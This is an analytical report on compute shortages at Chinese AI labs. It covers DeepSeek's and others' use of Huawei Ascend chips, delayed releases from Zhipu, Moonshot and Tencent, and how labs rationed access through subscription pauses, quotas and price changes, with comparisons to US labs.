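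If the main account is true, it is good evidence that Ascends were a poor substitute for Nvidia chips in mid-2025, at least for DeepSeek. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek was short of Nvidia chips, since DeepSeek tried Ascends partly because officials wanted it to, and it had enough Nvidia chips to go back to. On this reading, pressure from Beijing caused the delay more directly than US export controls did, though Beijing would have had less reason to apply it without the controls.

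### Which chips trained DeepSeek V4?

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026. The Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) presents the model as a symbolic break from reliance on Nvidia. That description is largely justified for inference. Huawei announced within hours that V4 ran on its 950PR and 950DT chips, as Chow and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. Several other Chinese chipmakers supported the model on its first day. TrendForce notes that only Nvidia had previously offered first-day support, while support for other companies' chips usually came months later.

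Support on release day means that the software works, but not that many users were getting their answers from these chips. The 950DT, for example, was still months from mass production. DeepSeek probably served V4 on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, but the proportions aren't public.

The evidence suggests that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips. According to the Hangzhou government, DeepSeek's technical report covers Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascends together for the first time, and says DeepSeek had verified that its method of spreading a model's experts across chips works on both. A fairly short test could establish that this important component works on Ascends, so the result doesn't show that DeepSeek trained V4 on them.

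Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next model fully on Huawei chips, which would extend a partnership based on inference. This would hardly be news if DeepSeek had already trained V4 on Ascends, so it very likely used Nvidia chips for most or all of V4's pre-training, though it has not confirmed this.

The Shenzhen work came after V4's release. In June 2026 the city's government announced that a team had post-trained all of V4-Pro's parameters on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, says Huawei led the team. The July technical report seems to cover the same project, but its title page names only the Shenzhen institute.

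The project taught V4-Pro to solve operations research problems, such as scheduling deliveries or planning where to build warehouses. Its average score on four tests rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. The team prepared about 10,000 worked examples and a larger body of text about the subject. Training a model of this size on Ascends at 34% utilization is an achievement, and the team did it within three months of V4's release.

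Refining an existing model is still much easier than creating one. Pre-training processes trillions of tokens, usually on many more than 1,000 chips, and starts from random weights instead of a model that already works. The Shenzhen result is therefore little evidence of how often a cluster of 10,000 or more Ascends would break down, or whether utilization would fall at that size. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, calls the result a leap but adds that Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training.

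### Models trained on Chinese chips

Huawei's models are the strongest evidence that Ascend chips can handle pre-training. In an April 2025 paper, Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. The model uses all of its parameters for every token, so the run took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. That is slightly more than DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro a year later.

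A month after that paper, they reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilization. They said the model performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1, which was then less than four months old.

Both papers appeared before the Financial Times wrote about R2, so the R2 story can't mean that training a large model on Ascends was impossible. Huawei had some advantages over DeepSeek, which had built its methods around Nvidia's hardware. Huawei used simulations to choose a design for Pangu Ultra MoE that suited its chips, and its engineers know CANN better than anyone. It also has a commercial reason to make its chips look good, and it might not publish its failed runs. Still, the Pangu models show that Ascends could train a model at roughly the scale of the best Chinese ones.

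Other companies have followed, mostly with less ambitious models. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, names several models trained on domestic chips, including Zhipu's image generator GLM-Image, LongCat-2.0-Preview from the delivery company Meituan, and BitCPM-CANN from ModelBest, a startup known for small models. Shen says the labs are experimenting with moving earlier phases of training to domestic chips, which suggests that most of them still run those phases on foreign chips.

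Zhipu may have gone further. Paul Triolo, a contributor to the report by Graylin and colleagues, writes that Zhipu has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Ascends. GLM-5.2 was among the leading Chinese models in July 2026, so if Zhipu did the full pre-training run on Ascends, it would be the best example of training on Chinese-made chips by a company other than Huawei. But "a version" could also mean a smaller model, or one that Zhipu only fine-tuned on Ascends.

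Chinese chips have had clearer success at inference. In December 2026, MiniMax said that its M4 model generates 1,589 tokens per second per chip on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). The speed of text generation depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and the 950DT has half as much as the GB300. Much of the result must therefore come from M4 itself, which may need less data per token than its rivals and keeps some of its working memory on ordinary solid-state drives. M4 would presumably run faster on a GB300, but the Ascend seems to be good enough for this model, which matters more to a lab that can't buy GB300s.

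### Are the chips too weak, or too few?

Practitioners at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 repeatedly described Huawei's accelerators as about two generations behind the leading foreign chips. One called them "less than H100". Graylin reports that Chinese labs therefore still train frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which they access through partners abroad, and that adapting models to Chinese chips takes extra engineering time.

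The chips' specifications support the practitioners' accounts. Huawei's newest chip has half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which started shipping in 2022. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, even though Huawei accelerated its plans for new chips in September 2026.

According to the summary at the top of Huxiu's copy of the transcript of Liang's May meeting with investors, he thought the belief that the software ecosystem for Chinese chips was poor could be overturned within a year. He saw production capacity as the only core bottleneck. DeepSeek was developing TileLang, a programming language that makes it easier to write kernels for different chips. ChinaTalk describes Liang as cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei's chips, though he gave few details. Liang wanted the investors to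 believe that DeepSeek had a way around the chip shortage, so some of this may be salesmanship.

DeepSeek has since published some of the software, releasing Ascend versions of TileLang and several of its kernel libraries on September 30, 2026. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, consider Huawei's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. But Epoch AI, at about the same time, judged Huawei's CANN to be years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

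This disagreement may partly reflect who is using the software. The Shenzhen team tripled its utilization, which shows that specialists can get much more out of an Ascend than the standard setup provides. The team built an AI agent to write better kernels, partly because existing AI models have seen far less code for Ascends than for Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek is unusually good at this kind of work, and a lab with weaker engineers would probably find Epoch AI's description more accurate.

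If Liang is right about the software, domestic chips become much more useful. According to ChinaTalk, Huawei had allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek. These are equivalent to 8,000 H100s and would add 40% to the stock of 20,000 that Liang mentioned. Pre-training V4-Pro on these chips alone would take about four months at the 11.67% utilization that the Shenzhen team started with, and six weeks at the 34.22% it ended with. Real runs would probably take longer, because DeepSeek's allocation is likely to be mostly 950PRs, which have slow memory.

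But better software can raise utilization only so far, since large training runs rarely get far beyond 40% or 50%. After that, more training compute has to come from more or faster chips. Estimates in H100-equivalents also assume that an Ascend achieves the same utilization as an H100. By this measure, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, but the real figure is lower until Ascends match H100 utilization.

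Supply is especially tight for the largest runs. Liang said that training the world's largest model would take 50,000 GB300s. Matching their arithmetic speed would take 250,000 Ascend 950s, almost 16 times DeepSeek's allocation. If the run needed 950DTs, it would occupy nearly four fifths of the ones Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The run would also have five times as many chips that could fail.

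The two diagnoses are also connected. Huawei needs more chips because each one is slow, and both problems come partly from manufacturing, which fixing CANN wouldn't improve. Shan and Patel report that only a fraction of the 950's processors and memory stacks meet the intended specification, so Huawei sells the weaker ones in a range of slower versions.

Liang's diagnosis affects how much of the shortage US export controls can explain. The controls didn't make Huawei's CANN software immature, and they may even help Huawei improve it by pushing Chinese labs to use Ascend chips and report bugs. But the controls on chipmaking tools and memory directly limit chip production. If software stops being the main problem, the controls will account for a larger share of the remaining shortage.

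DeepSeek's V5 will be the most informative test, if DeepSeek trains it on the Ascend 950 in 2027 as Li reports. A successful run would show that a leading independent lab can train a frontier model on Huawei's chips, but not that the lab prefers them. Triolo expects Moonshot to keep its most important pre-training on Nvidia chips as long as it can get them, and to move only if the 950 proves reliable over long runs or access to Nvidia becomes too risky. The November rule on remote access has made it more likely that access will become too risky, so Chinese labs may start training on Ascends before the chips are a good substitute.

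## Has a shortage of compute delayed new models?

DeepSeek's R2 is the best-known late Chinese model, but one failed attempt to train it on Huawei's chips is weak evidence that a shortage of compute generally delays models. Showing that a shortage delayed a particular model requires a release date stated in advance, evidence that the model missed it, and a source who links the delay to compute.

A shortage can also limit a lab's models without delaying them. A lab with half the chips can either take twice as long over a training run or finish on time with half the computation, for example by training a model with 30% fewer active parameters on 30% fewer tokens. Liang said that DeepSeek sizes its models to fit the compute it has, according to Huxiu's copy of the transcript.

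The table lists the main cases other than R2.

| Model | Expected date | Released | Stated cause of delay | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek announced none | Preview on April 24, 2026 | None | Company release |
| Tencent's Hunyuan models up to Hy3 | None known | Hy3 preview in late April 2026, full version in July | Severe compute shortage across the company | Named executive |
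| Tencent Hy4 | "Soon", as of August 12, 2026 | Preview on August 28, full version on November 4 | None | Company results |
| Zhipu GLM-5.5 | November 2026 | Not in November; new target is the end of 2026 | Partly safeguards against distillation | Unnamed insiders |
| Moonshot Kimi K4 | About January 2027, at Moonshot's usual interval | Not yet due; forecast for mid-2027 | Possible loss of compute abroad | Unnamed insiders |
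| Tencent Hy5 | Around the new year, a market expectation | Not yet due | Reduced access to compute | Company president |

### What has already slipped?

GLM-5.5 is the clearest case of a model missing its planned release date in 2026. Two people told Reuters that Zhipu had planned to release the roughly 3-trillion-parameter model in November (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Zhipu now aims for the end of the year (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). In the meantime, it released what Constantin calls a stopgap, GLM-5.4, which is based on a smaller existing model.

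Zhipu's November target seems to have become public only with the news that the company would miss it, so outsiders couldn't check the plan in advance. This is a minor weakness, since two insiders agreed on the date. A bigger problem is that the cause of the delay is unclear. One insider said that tougher safeguards against distillation were partly to blame, and neither article quotes anyone who blames a lack of chips for the delay so far. A chip shortage could also have contributed, but so could an ordinary technical problem.

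The November rule on remote access can't explain much of the delay either. It took effect on November 19, when a model due that month should have been nearly finished. The insiders say only that the rule could cause a further delay, pushing GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

DeepSeek V4 doesn't meet the standard, because DeepSeek never announced a release date for it. However, the V4 preview came sixteen months after V3, and in between DeepSeek released R1 and updates to V3 but no new base model.

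V4-Pro's pre-training took nearly three times as much computation as V3's. On the 2,048 H800s that trained V3, at the same utilization, it would have lasted about five and a half months, compared with two for V3. A cluster that small could therefore account for roughly three or four of the sixteen months, and for more if it also slowed experiments. But DeepSeek had probably added chips by then. It also had to make a new design stable, which takes researchers' time as well as computation, and it spent part of 2025 on the failed attempt to train R2. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much each cause contributed.

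The best on-the-record evidence of a past slowdown comes from Tencent. In August 2026 Tang Daosheng, who heads its cloud business, responded to critics who said Tencent had been slow in AI. He wrote in an internal publication that a severe, company-wide shortage of compute had slowed model training and product development and done considerable damage (郑, 2026, *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑*).

Tang was defending his company, and a chip shortage is a more comfortable explanation than bad decisions. He also mentioned that Tencent had rebuilt Hunyuan several times, which would have delayed its work by months however many chips it had. He named no model that missed a date. His statement therefore supports the claim that a shortage slowed Tencent's work, but doesn't establish by how much.

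Tencent's accounts make Tang's explanation more believable. According to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentary on Tencent's results, the company went from 146.9 billion yuan of net cash at the end of March to 13.7 billion yuan of net debt at the end of September, mainly because it prepaid for compute. Managers had said a quarter earlier that Tencent could make a profit of more than 30% by reselling compute it had prepaid for a few months before. A company doesn't usually borrow to buy something it has enough of, and the resale price suggests other buyers were short as well.

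But by the third quarter Tencent was also renting more of its GPUs to outside customers, which is odd for a company that lacks the chips to train its models. The leased chips may be better suited to inference than to training. 卫夕指北 attributes the leasing partly to investors wanting to see revenue, and partly to efficiency gains that freed up some capacity. Either way, Tencent had some freedom in how it used its chips and didn't put all the available ones into its next model.

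Tencent's latest model, Hy4, is not a clear example of a delay. On August 12 the company said it planned to release Hy4 soon, according to TechWeb's *腾讯Q2财报* (2026). The preview came 16 days later and the full version after 12 weeks. The preview was surely on time, but whether the full version was depends on how one interprets "soon".

### What do the labs expect to slip?

The most specific forecast is that if Moonshot lost all its access to compute abroad, the time between its major models could grow from six months to twelve or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. Cornelißen notes that this figure, like the others about Zhipu and Moonshot, comes from insiders. Cornelißen and Constantin draw on the same Reuters reporting, so their agreement doesn't make the forecast more certain.

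The forecast is at least arithmetically plausible. If each new model takes a fixed amount of computation and nothing else takes time, Moonshot would have to lose half its compute for the interval between models to double from six months to twelve. If two of the six months go to work that doesn't depend on chips, the other four would have to stretch to ten, which corresponds to losing 60% of its compute.

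Hutong Research estimates that Chinese firms as a whole get about 30% of their AI compute from abroad. If a lab lost 30% of its compute, its interval would grow from six months to less than nine. The forecast therefore implies that Moonshot depends on foreign data centres much more than the average Chinese firm does. Other reporting supports this. Constantin writes that Moonshot rents computing abroad to train its models, and Cornelißen writes that The Information reported that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to developing K3.

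Moonshot may not lose all of this access. Reuters' sources say it plans to approach Chinese chipmakers and is trying to rent more capacity in Europe. A large cluster there would also need a licence. Moonshot could also keep to its schedule by making K4 smaller. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had already slowed its work, so part of any delay might have happened without the rule.

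Zhipu seems less exposed because it has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. But one insider thought the rule could delay GLM-5.5. This makes sense only if Zhipu still relies on rented foreign chips for some of the work, or expects more competition for chips inside China.

The warning that Tencent may need longer to release its next Hunyuan model comes from a named speaker, Martin Lau, on the company's earnings call. He said that limits affected both the compute Tencent rents and the compute it builds itself, according to TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026). He added that Tencent's computing efficiency was rising quickly every year, which would offset some of the loss.

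Another Tencent executive, James Mitchell, said on the call that the company was withdrawing from some prepaid compute contracts because of the recent changes. This is stronger evidence than a warning, because Tencent is giving up capacity that it had already paid for and evidently wanted. Mitchell expected no such trouble with inference, which Tencent can run on what he called a surprisingly limited number of Chinese chips.

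It will be hard to tell whether Hy5 is late, because the date around the new year is a market expectation reported by 卫夕指北, not a promise from Tencent. Tencent released the previews of Hy3 and Hy4 about four months apart, and the full versions were also about four months apart. At that pace, a preview of Hy5 would come at the end of December 2026 and the full model in March 2027.

However, the Hunyuan team said in November that it wants the next generation to be much bigger and is investing heavily in reinforcement learning, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026). A much bigger model would probably take longer to train even without the new rule. Tencent could train it sooner with more chips, so a long wait would still be partly due to limited compute, but not necessarily to the new rule.

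Benjamin Ho, the Maybank analyst, expects the slowdown to be general. He told Kok and colleagues that new models and their launches would "slow down significantly" and that the problem would probably get worse in the coming months. Ho doesn't develop models, so he has no delays of his own to excuse, but he based his forecast on the same rule as everyone else, not on delays he had seen.

### How regular have releases been?

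Moonshot's release record is the best argument against the idea that a shortage of compute has already delayed Chinese models. Whatever shortage it had, the company released models six months apart, with Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The models also got larger, and K3's pre-training probably took three to ten times as much computation as K2's.

This record shows little about what Moonshot could have done with more chips. With them, it might have released a model as large as K3 in January. Moonshot also kept to its schedule while it could rent Nvidia chips abroad, which it now stands to lose, so the record doesn't refute the forecast that losing them would slow the company down.

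The intervals between releases at US labs don't suggest that Chinese labs are unusually slow. xAI took five months to get from Grok 3 to Grok 4, about the same as Moonshot's interval. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, much longer than the 16 months between DeepSeek's V3 and V4, though it released several other models in between. According to a headline in DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, 15 months after GPT-5.

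These comparisons are weak evidence, because companies choose what to call a new generation. Moonshot could have named K2.5 "K3", and Tencent reports a new major version every two months on average but counts a preview and the finished model as separate versions. It would be fairer to compare how much training compute and capability each release added, but labs often don't publish the compute.

US labs also miss release dates, as Google did with Gemini 3.5 Pro. In April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a delay to GPT-5, partly because the company wanted enough capacity to meet expected demand. Since a lab with as many chips as OpenAI can postpone a model over capacity, a Chinese lab's delay doesn't show that its shortage is worse than an American lab's, even if it openly blames compute.

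There is also no way to calculate which side misses its release dates more often, because labs rarely publish their plans and reporters are more likely to learn of a plan when it has gone wrong. A list of leaked delays will therefore make any lab look less punctual than it is.

### What would releases in 2027 show?

The release date of GLM-5.5 will be the earliest test. If Zhipu releases it by the end of 2026, the November rule will have added no delay beyond the one Zhipu had already accepted. A release in the first quarter of 2027 or later would match the insider's forecast, but a source would still have to attribute the delay to lost compute, since the distillation safeguards could cause the same delay.

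Kimi K4's release date alone won't show whether a compute cutoff delays new models. Six months after K3 is January 2027, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until about February 17 to get a licence, so Moonshot may be able to finish most of K4's training on rented chips before it loses them. A release in January or February would refute the prediction that K4 will slip to the middle of the year. It wouldn't refute the claim that a complete cutoff would double the interval between models, because the cutoff wouldn't yet have happened. K5 would then be a better test of that claim.

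If K4 comes out in the middle of 2027 and Moonshot has clearly lost its foreign capacity by then, that will support the forecast. If K4 comes out on time with no more active parameters or training tokens than K3, the shortage may have reduced the model's scale instead of delaying it. The strongest evidence against the forecast would be an on-time K4 that took several times as much computation as K3, unless Moonshot had kept its access to foreign compute through licences or indirect routes.

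By the spring, it should be easier to tell whether a shortage of compute has delayed Tencent's next model, Hy5. A preview by January would suggest that Lau was too pessimistic, while having no preview until the summer would support him. A long wait would be easier to interpret if Tencent disclosed the model's size, because a training run a few times larger than Hy4's could explain some of the delay.

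DeepSeek's V5 will mostly be a test of Huawei's chips, because DeepSeek reportedly plans to train it on Ascends, according to industry sources who spoke to the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (海豚研究, 2026) expects pre-training to start at the end of 2026 at the earliest, with no results before 2027. If V5 came out by August 2027, the wait would be no longer than the sixteen months before the last release.

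A delay to V5 would be ambiguous evidence of a compute shortage. Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek can't buy the compute it needs. If so, it is using Ascend chips out of necessity, and any trouble they cause would be due to the shortage. But Shan and Patel also mention pressure to build an entirely Chinese system. If DeepSeek chose Ascends for political reasons, a delay caused by that choice would not be evidence of a shortage.

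Comparing the labs with each other would be more informative than any single release date. If the loss of overseas compute is causing delays, Moonshot's models should be delayed more than those of Zhipu, which has its own data centre, and US labs should keep their usual pace. If the gaps between releases grow by a similar amount in both countries, it is more likely that all the labs are training larger models. Moonshot and Zhipu have also both had trouble with distillation safeguards, which could delay their models too, so a delay at a lab that distils little would be easier to attribute to a shortage of chips.

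## Are Chinese labs rationing access to their models?

A lab that is short of chips can still release its models on time if it serves fewer users or serves them more slowly.

### How users compete with training runs

Suppose a lab has 20,000 chips and needs 8,000 of them at busy times to answer users, which leaves 12,000 for training and experiments. If a launch raises requests by half, serving takes 12,000 chips and leaves 8,000 for research. A training run that would have taken 100 days on 12,000 chips then takes 150 days on 8,000. If requests rise to two and a half times their original level, serving takes all 20,000 chips and leaves none for research.

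A lab with eight times as many chips, split in the same way, would have 96,000 for research. Losing 4,000 to new users would reduce that number by only about 4%. But if the lab also has eight times as many users, and their requests also rise by half, it loses a third of its research chips, just like the smaller lab. Having more chips than a rival therefore helps in a surge only if the extra demand isn't proportionally larger too.

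The load also depends on what each user does. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, the compute needed rises nearly a hundredfold. Reasoning models are one cause of heavier use, because a model that writes 9,500 tokens of working before a 500-token answer generates 20 times as many tokens as one that writes only the answer.

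Agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly, add even more demand for compute. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record of its work, the record ends up at 100,000 tokens, but a model that rereads all of it at every step processes about 2.5 million. Providers avoid most of this rereading by storing (caching) the results of earlier reading. At K3's launch, Kimi charged 2 yuan per million input tokens for cached text and 20 yuan for new text, which suggests that caching saves much of the compute but not all of it.

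Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reports that Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said agents such as OpenClaw use tens or hundreds of times more tokens per task. It also cites an estimate by the brokerage CITIC Securities that weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, was seven to eight times as high in April 2026 as a year earlier, with much of the growth coming from Chinese models. One marketplace may not be representative, but no estimate shows China's chip supply growing nearly that fast.

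Bigger models also raise the load. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2, so it needs more than three times as much arithmetic per token. Moonshot would have needed roughly three times the compute to answer the same questions from all of K2's users with K3. K3's more efficient attention saves some of that compute on long texts.

Justin Lin described this trade-off when he contrasted Alibaba with OpenAI at the AGI-Next summit in January. At Qwen, he said, "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources" (Business Today). He gave no percentage, and Alibaba also runs a large cloud business, so "delivery" may include more than answering Qwen's own users. But he did identify research as what loses out. A few weeks later, Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential work over the Spring Festival holiday to free compute for its models, according to Caixin, which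 suggests that managers thought the models were getting too little.

### Moonshot stops taking new subscribers

On July 19, 2026, three days after releasing K3, Moonshot stopped selling subscriptions to new consumers. *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (杨, 2026) reproduces the company's notice in full. Moonshot wrote that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecasts and were approaching the limit of its clusters. It said existing subscribers would keep all their benefits and that it would gradually open new places as more compute arrived. The notice is good evidence of how severe the shortage was, but it doesn't show how long the shortage lasted, because Moonshot set no date for a full reopening.

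Moonshot also promised that "all available computing resources" would go to existing subscribers, as translated in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (Liu and Zhang, 2026). Taken literally, this would have stopped the company's research, so it more likely meant all the chips set aside for serving users. Moonshot hasn't disclosed whether it moved any chips over from training. The company said it would sell the coding tool separately from the other Kimi products to match compute to use more precisely. That would make sense if programmers running agents were a minority of users but accounted for much of the load.

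Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said the pause showed that Moonshot didn't have enough chips for the surge, but thought the main reason was probably that the company hadn't foreseen how popular K3 would be (ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026)). A bad forecast explains why Moonshot was unprepared on July 19, but a wider shortage could still have slowed its recovery by limiting how fast it could get more chips.

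A day before Moonshot began turning away customers, its president, Zhang Yutong, said the launch had brought the largest one-day rise in annualized revenue in the company's history. Refusing sales when customers were most eager to pay probably cost Moonshot too much revenue to have been a publicity stunt.

Moonshot could have charged more instead of pausing sign-ups. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) describes K3's pricing as aggressive, and a low price makes any shortage look worse. Flat-rate subscriptions add to the problem because heavy users pay no more than light ones. The notice covered only new consumer subscriptions, not businesses that pay by the token, so Moonshot may have turned away some customers it would have lost money on.

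Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best US models, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). This could be a sign of a compute shortage, because a provider can serve more users on each chip by processing their requests in larger batches, which makes everyone wait longer. But slowness alone is weak evidence, because K3 is a very large model, and a model that size would be slow on many systems even with few users.

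The July pause wasn't an isolated case. Limits on how many tokens per minute customers could buy tightened soon after Moonshot released K2.5 in January, and some businesses committed or prepaid tens of millions of dollars for priority access, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), which cites the Chinese outlet Jiemian. The prepayments suggest that these customers expected capacity to be scarce.

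After launching K3.1 Pro in October, Moonshot apologized for limiting subscribers' use and for using up their quotas unnecessarily, and gave them back a quarter of their monthly allowance (Reuters' *Moonshot resets subscriber quotas after Kimi K3.1 Pro launch issues* (2026)). Moonshot had been able to protect its existing subscribers in July, but in October they hit the limits. Software caused some of the problem, because the model was handing too many subtasks to other agents and writing longer outputs than it needed to. Moonshot reduced the load by adjusting the settings, without adding chips.

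Money may also have been part of the problem. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March, which would rent about 5,700 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. Moonshot had also raised $500 million in late 2025, so it could afford more than that, but it had to pay for training out of the same funds.

Releasing K3's weights on July 27 gave Moonshot an unusual way around its own limit. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that opening a model lets other companies serve it with their own computing power. The weights are a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and holding them in memory takes 20 H100s. Few individuals can run K3 at home, but a cloud company can, and an American provider could run it on chips that Moonshot isn't allowed to buy. A shortage at Moonshot therefore limits its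 revenue more than it limits public access to K3.

### Caps and quotas at other companies

Zhipu started rationing earlier and continued longer. Wallstreetcn's *Demand is too hot!* (2026) reports that from January 23, Zhipu cut daily sales of new subscriptions to its GLM Coding Plan by 80%. The release of GLM-4.7 had brought in so many users that some got errors for making too many requests at once, or had to wait at busy times. China Economic Review's *Computing constraints force Z.ai to restrict sign-ups for new AI product* adds that Zhipu promised to crack down on "malicious" use, so it evidently thought some of the load wasn't genuine demand.

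In February, Zhipu invited companies with large pools of chips to help it run its models, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026). In April it gave refunds to some subscribers. Three people told Liu and Osawa that Zhipu has also considered designing its own chip (*China’s AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip*). A new chip takes about three years to develop, so this suggests Zhipu expects the shortage to last more than a few months, although it may also want a custom chip to save money.

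By July 30, Zhipu was selling new subscribers a plan with a different way of counting use. Zhipu's notice *老用户权益说明* (2026) lists the limits for existing subscribers on the previous plans:

| Plan | Price per month (yuan) | Prompts per five hours | Prompts per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 49 | 80 | 400 |
| Pro | 149 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Max | 469 | 1,600 | 8,000 |

Zhipu estimated that each prompt calls the model 15 to 30 times. A Lite subscriber who used the full weekly allowance would therefore trigger 6,000 to 12,000 calls a week for 49 yuan (about $7) a month. No company could offer unlimited calls at that price, however many chips it had, because each call costs money.

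The peak rate is more informative. On weekday afternoons between two and six, the stronger models used up the allowance three times as fast, which left a Lite subscriber about 27 prompts in five hours instead of 80. This moves work to quieter hours, and Zhipu would gain little from that if it had plenty of idle chips in the afternoon. But it may still have had spare capacity at night, when it could use some of the same chips for experiments.

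Other companies used similar measures in the first months of 2026, according to Caixin's April article. The company details come from Caixin's AI-generated digest of the article, so some may be wrong.

| Company | What it limited |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | Switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant over the Spring Festival and set periodic quotas on its cloud services |
| Alibaba Cloud | Stopped selling its basic coding package in April; the premium package often sold out |
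| Tencent Cloud and Baidu | Set periodic quotas for heavy users |
| MiniMax | Had overloaded or suspended services |

Caixin also lists an outage of almost 12 hours at DeepSeek in late March. An outage can have many causes, such as a faulty update, so this is poor evidence of rationing unless something links it to demand.

The involvement of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent matters more than any single piece of evidence. A startup that restricts access may lack money, but these three can afford far more chips than they can get, so a lack of money is a less likely explanation for their limits. Some of the quotas could still reflect a choice to keep chips for more profitable customers, as any cloud company does when it has little spare capacity.

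### Is a high price a form of rationing?

Zhipu raised the price of its coding plan by 30% to 60% on February 12, and the price of direct access to its models by 67% to 100%. Caixin reports that other model developers and cloud providers also raised prices that spring. If demand exceeds supply, raising prices is the standard way to balance them.

But Zhipu had another reason to charge more. In the first half of 2025 it spent 1,595 million yuan on research and development alone, more than eight times its revenue of 191 million. A company losing that much would want higher prices even if it had idle chips. The increase also didn't apply to existing subscribers, as Li and Cash reported for Reuters. It could therefore slow the growth of Zhipu's load but not reduce its existing load.

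Liang's remarks to DeepSeek's investors in May raise a further doubt, if the leaked transcript is accurate. He said that raising DeepSeek's prices by half, or even doubling them, would make little difference to the number of tokens people use, and that cutting them further would attract few new users because everyone can already afford the service (李 and 温).

If that holds for other Chinese labs, price increases as large as Zhipu's mostly raise revenue and do little to ration demand. If a lab doubles its price and use falls by 10%, it still needs 90% as many chips, but its revenue rises by 80%. A profit-seeking company would make that change whether or not it was short of compute. Weak sensitivity to price would also explain why labs with too many users resort to caps and closed sign-ups, which limit use directly.

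Liang says DeepSeek charges less than it could. It aims to set prices that recover the cost of its equipment in ten months. He described this as a sixfold profit, which fits equipment that lasts five years. He thinks this margin is low enough to keep other companies from undercutting DeepSeek by offering its own open models for less.

According to 凤凰网财经, Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had first priced V4 high because it feared too much demand, then cut the price to a quarter of that level. The meeting reportedly took place less than four weeks after V4's preview, so the high price didn't last long.

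The high price seems at odds with his claim that demand barely responds to price. Both can be true if demand is insensitive around the current price but falls off at four times that level. Or DeepSeek may have learned how insensitive its users were only by cutting the price. Either way, a lab with too few chips to serve its users wouldn't cut its price by 75%. The cut is good evidence that DeepSeek had enough capacity for inference in May 2026, even though Liang said it lacked the compute to train larger models.

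DeepSeek's position was quite different from Moonshot's or Zhipu's, perhaps partly because of where demand comes from. Graylin and colleagues report that text models earn little inside China, and that foreign customers have become the main source of growth and account for a growing share of Chinese labs' revenue. A lab whose coding tools become popular with foreign programmers can run out of chips while another Chinese lab is looking for customers.

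### US labs limit their users too

Rationing shows that demand exceeds capacity at the going price, but not that export controls are the reason, because American companies ration too. On April 4, 2026, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code announced that subscriptions would no longer cover third-party tools such as OpenClaw, according to Caixin. These agents managed their context so inefficiently that they used too many tokens to be profitable at a flat price. Zhipu was struggling with the same kind of tool at the time.

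Moonshot's pause has a precedent at OpenAI, which stopped selling new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions in November 2023 after a surge in use and took about a month to start again. OpenAI could legally buy any chip on the market and could use Microsoft's data centres. A pause of a few weeks after a popular launch is therefore within the normal range for a fast-growing AI company.

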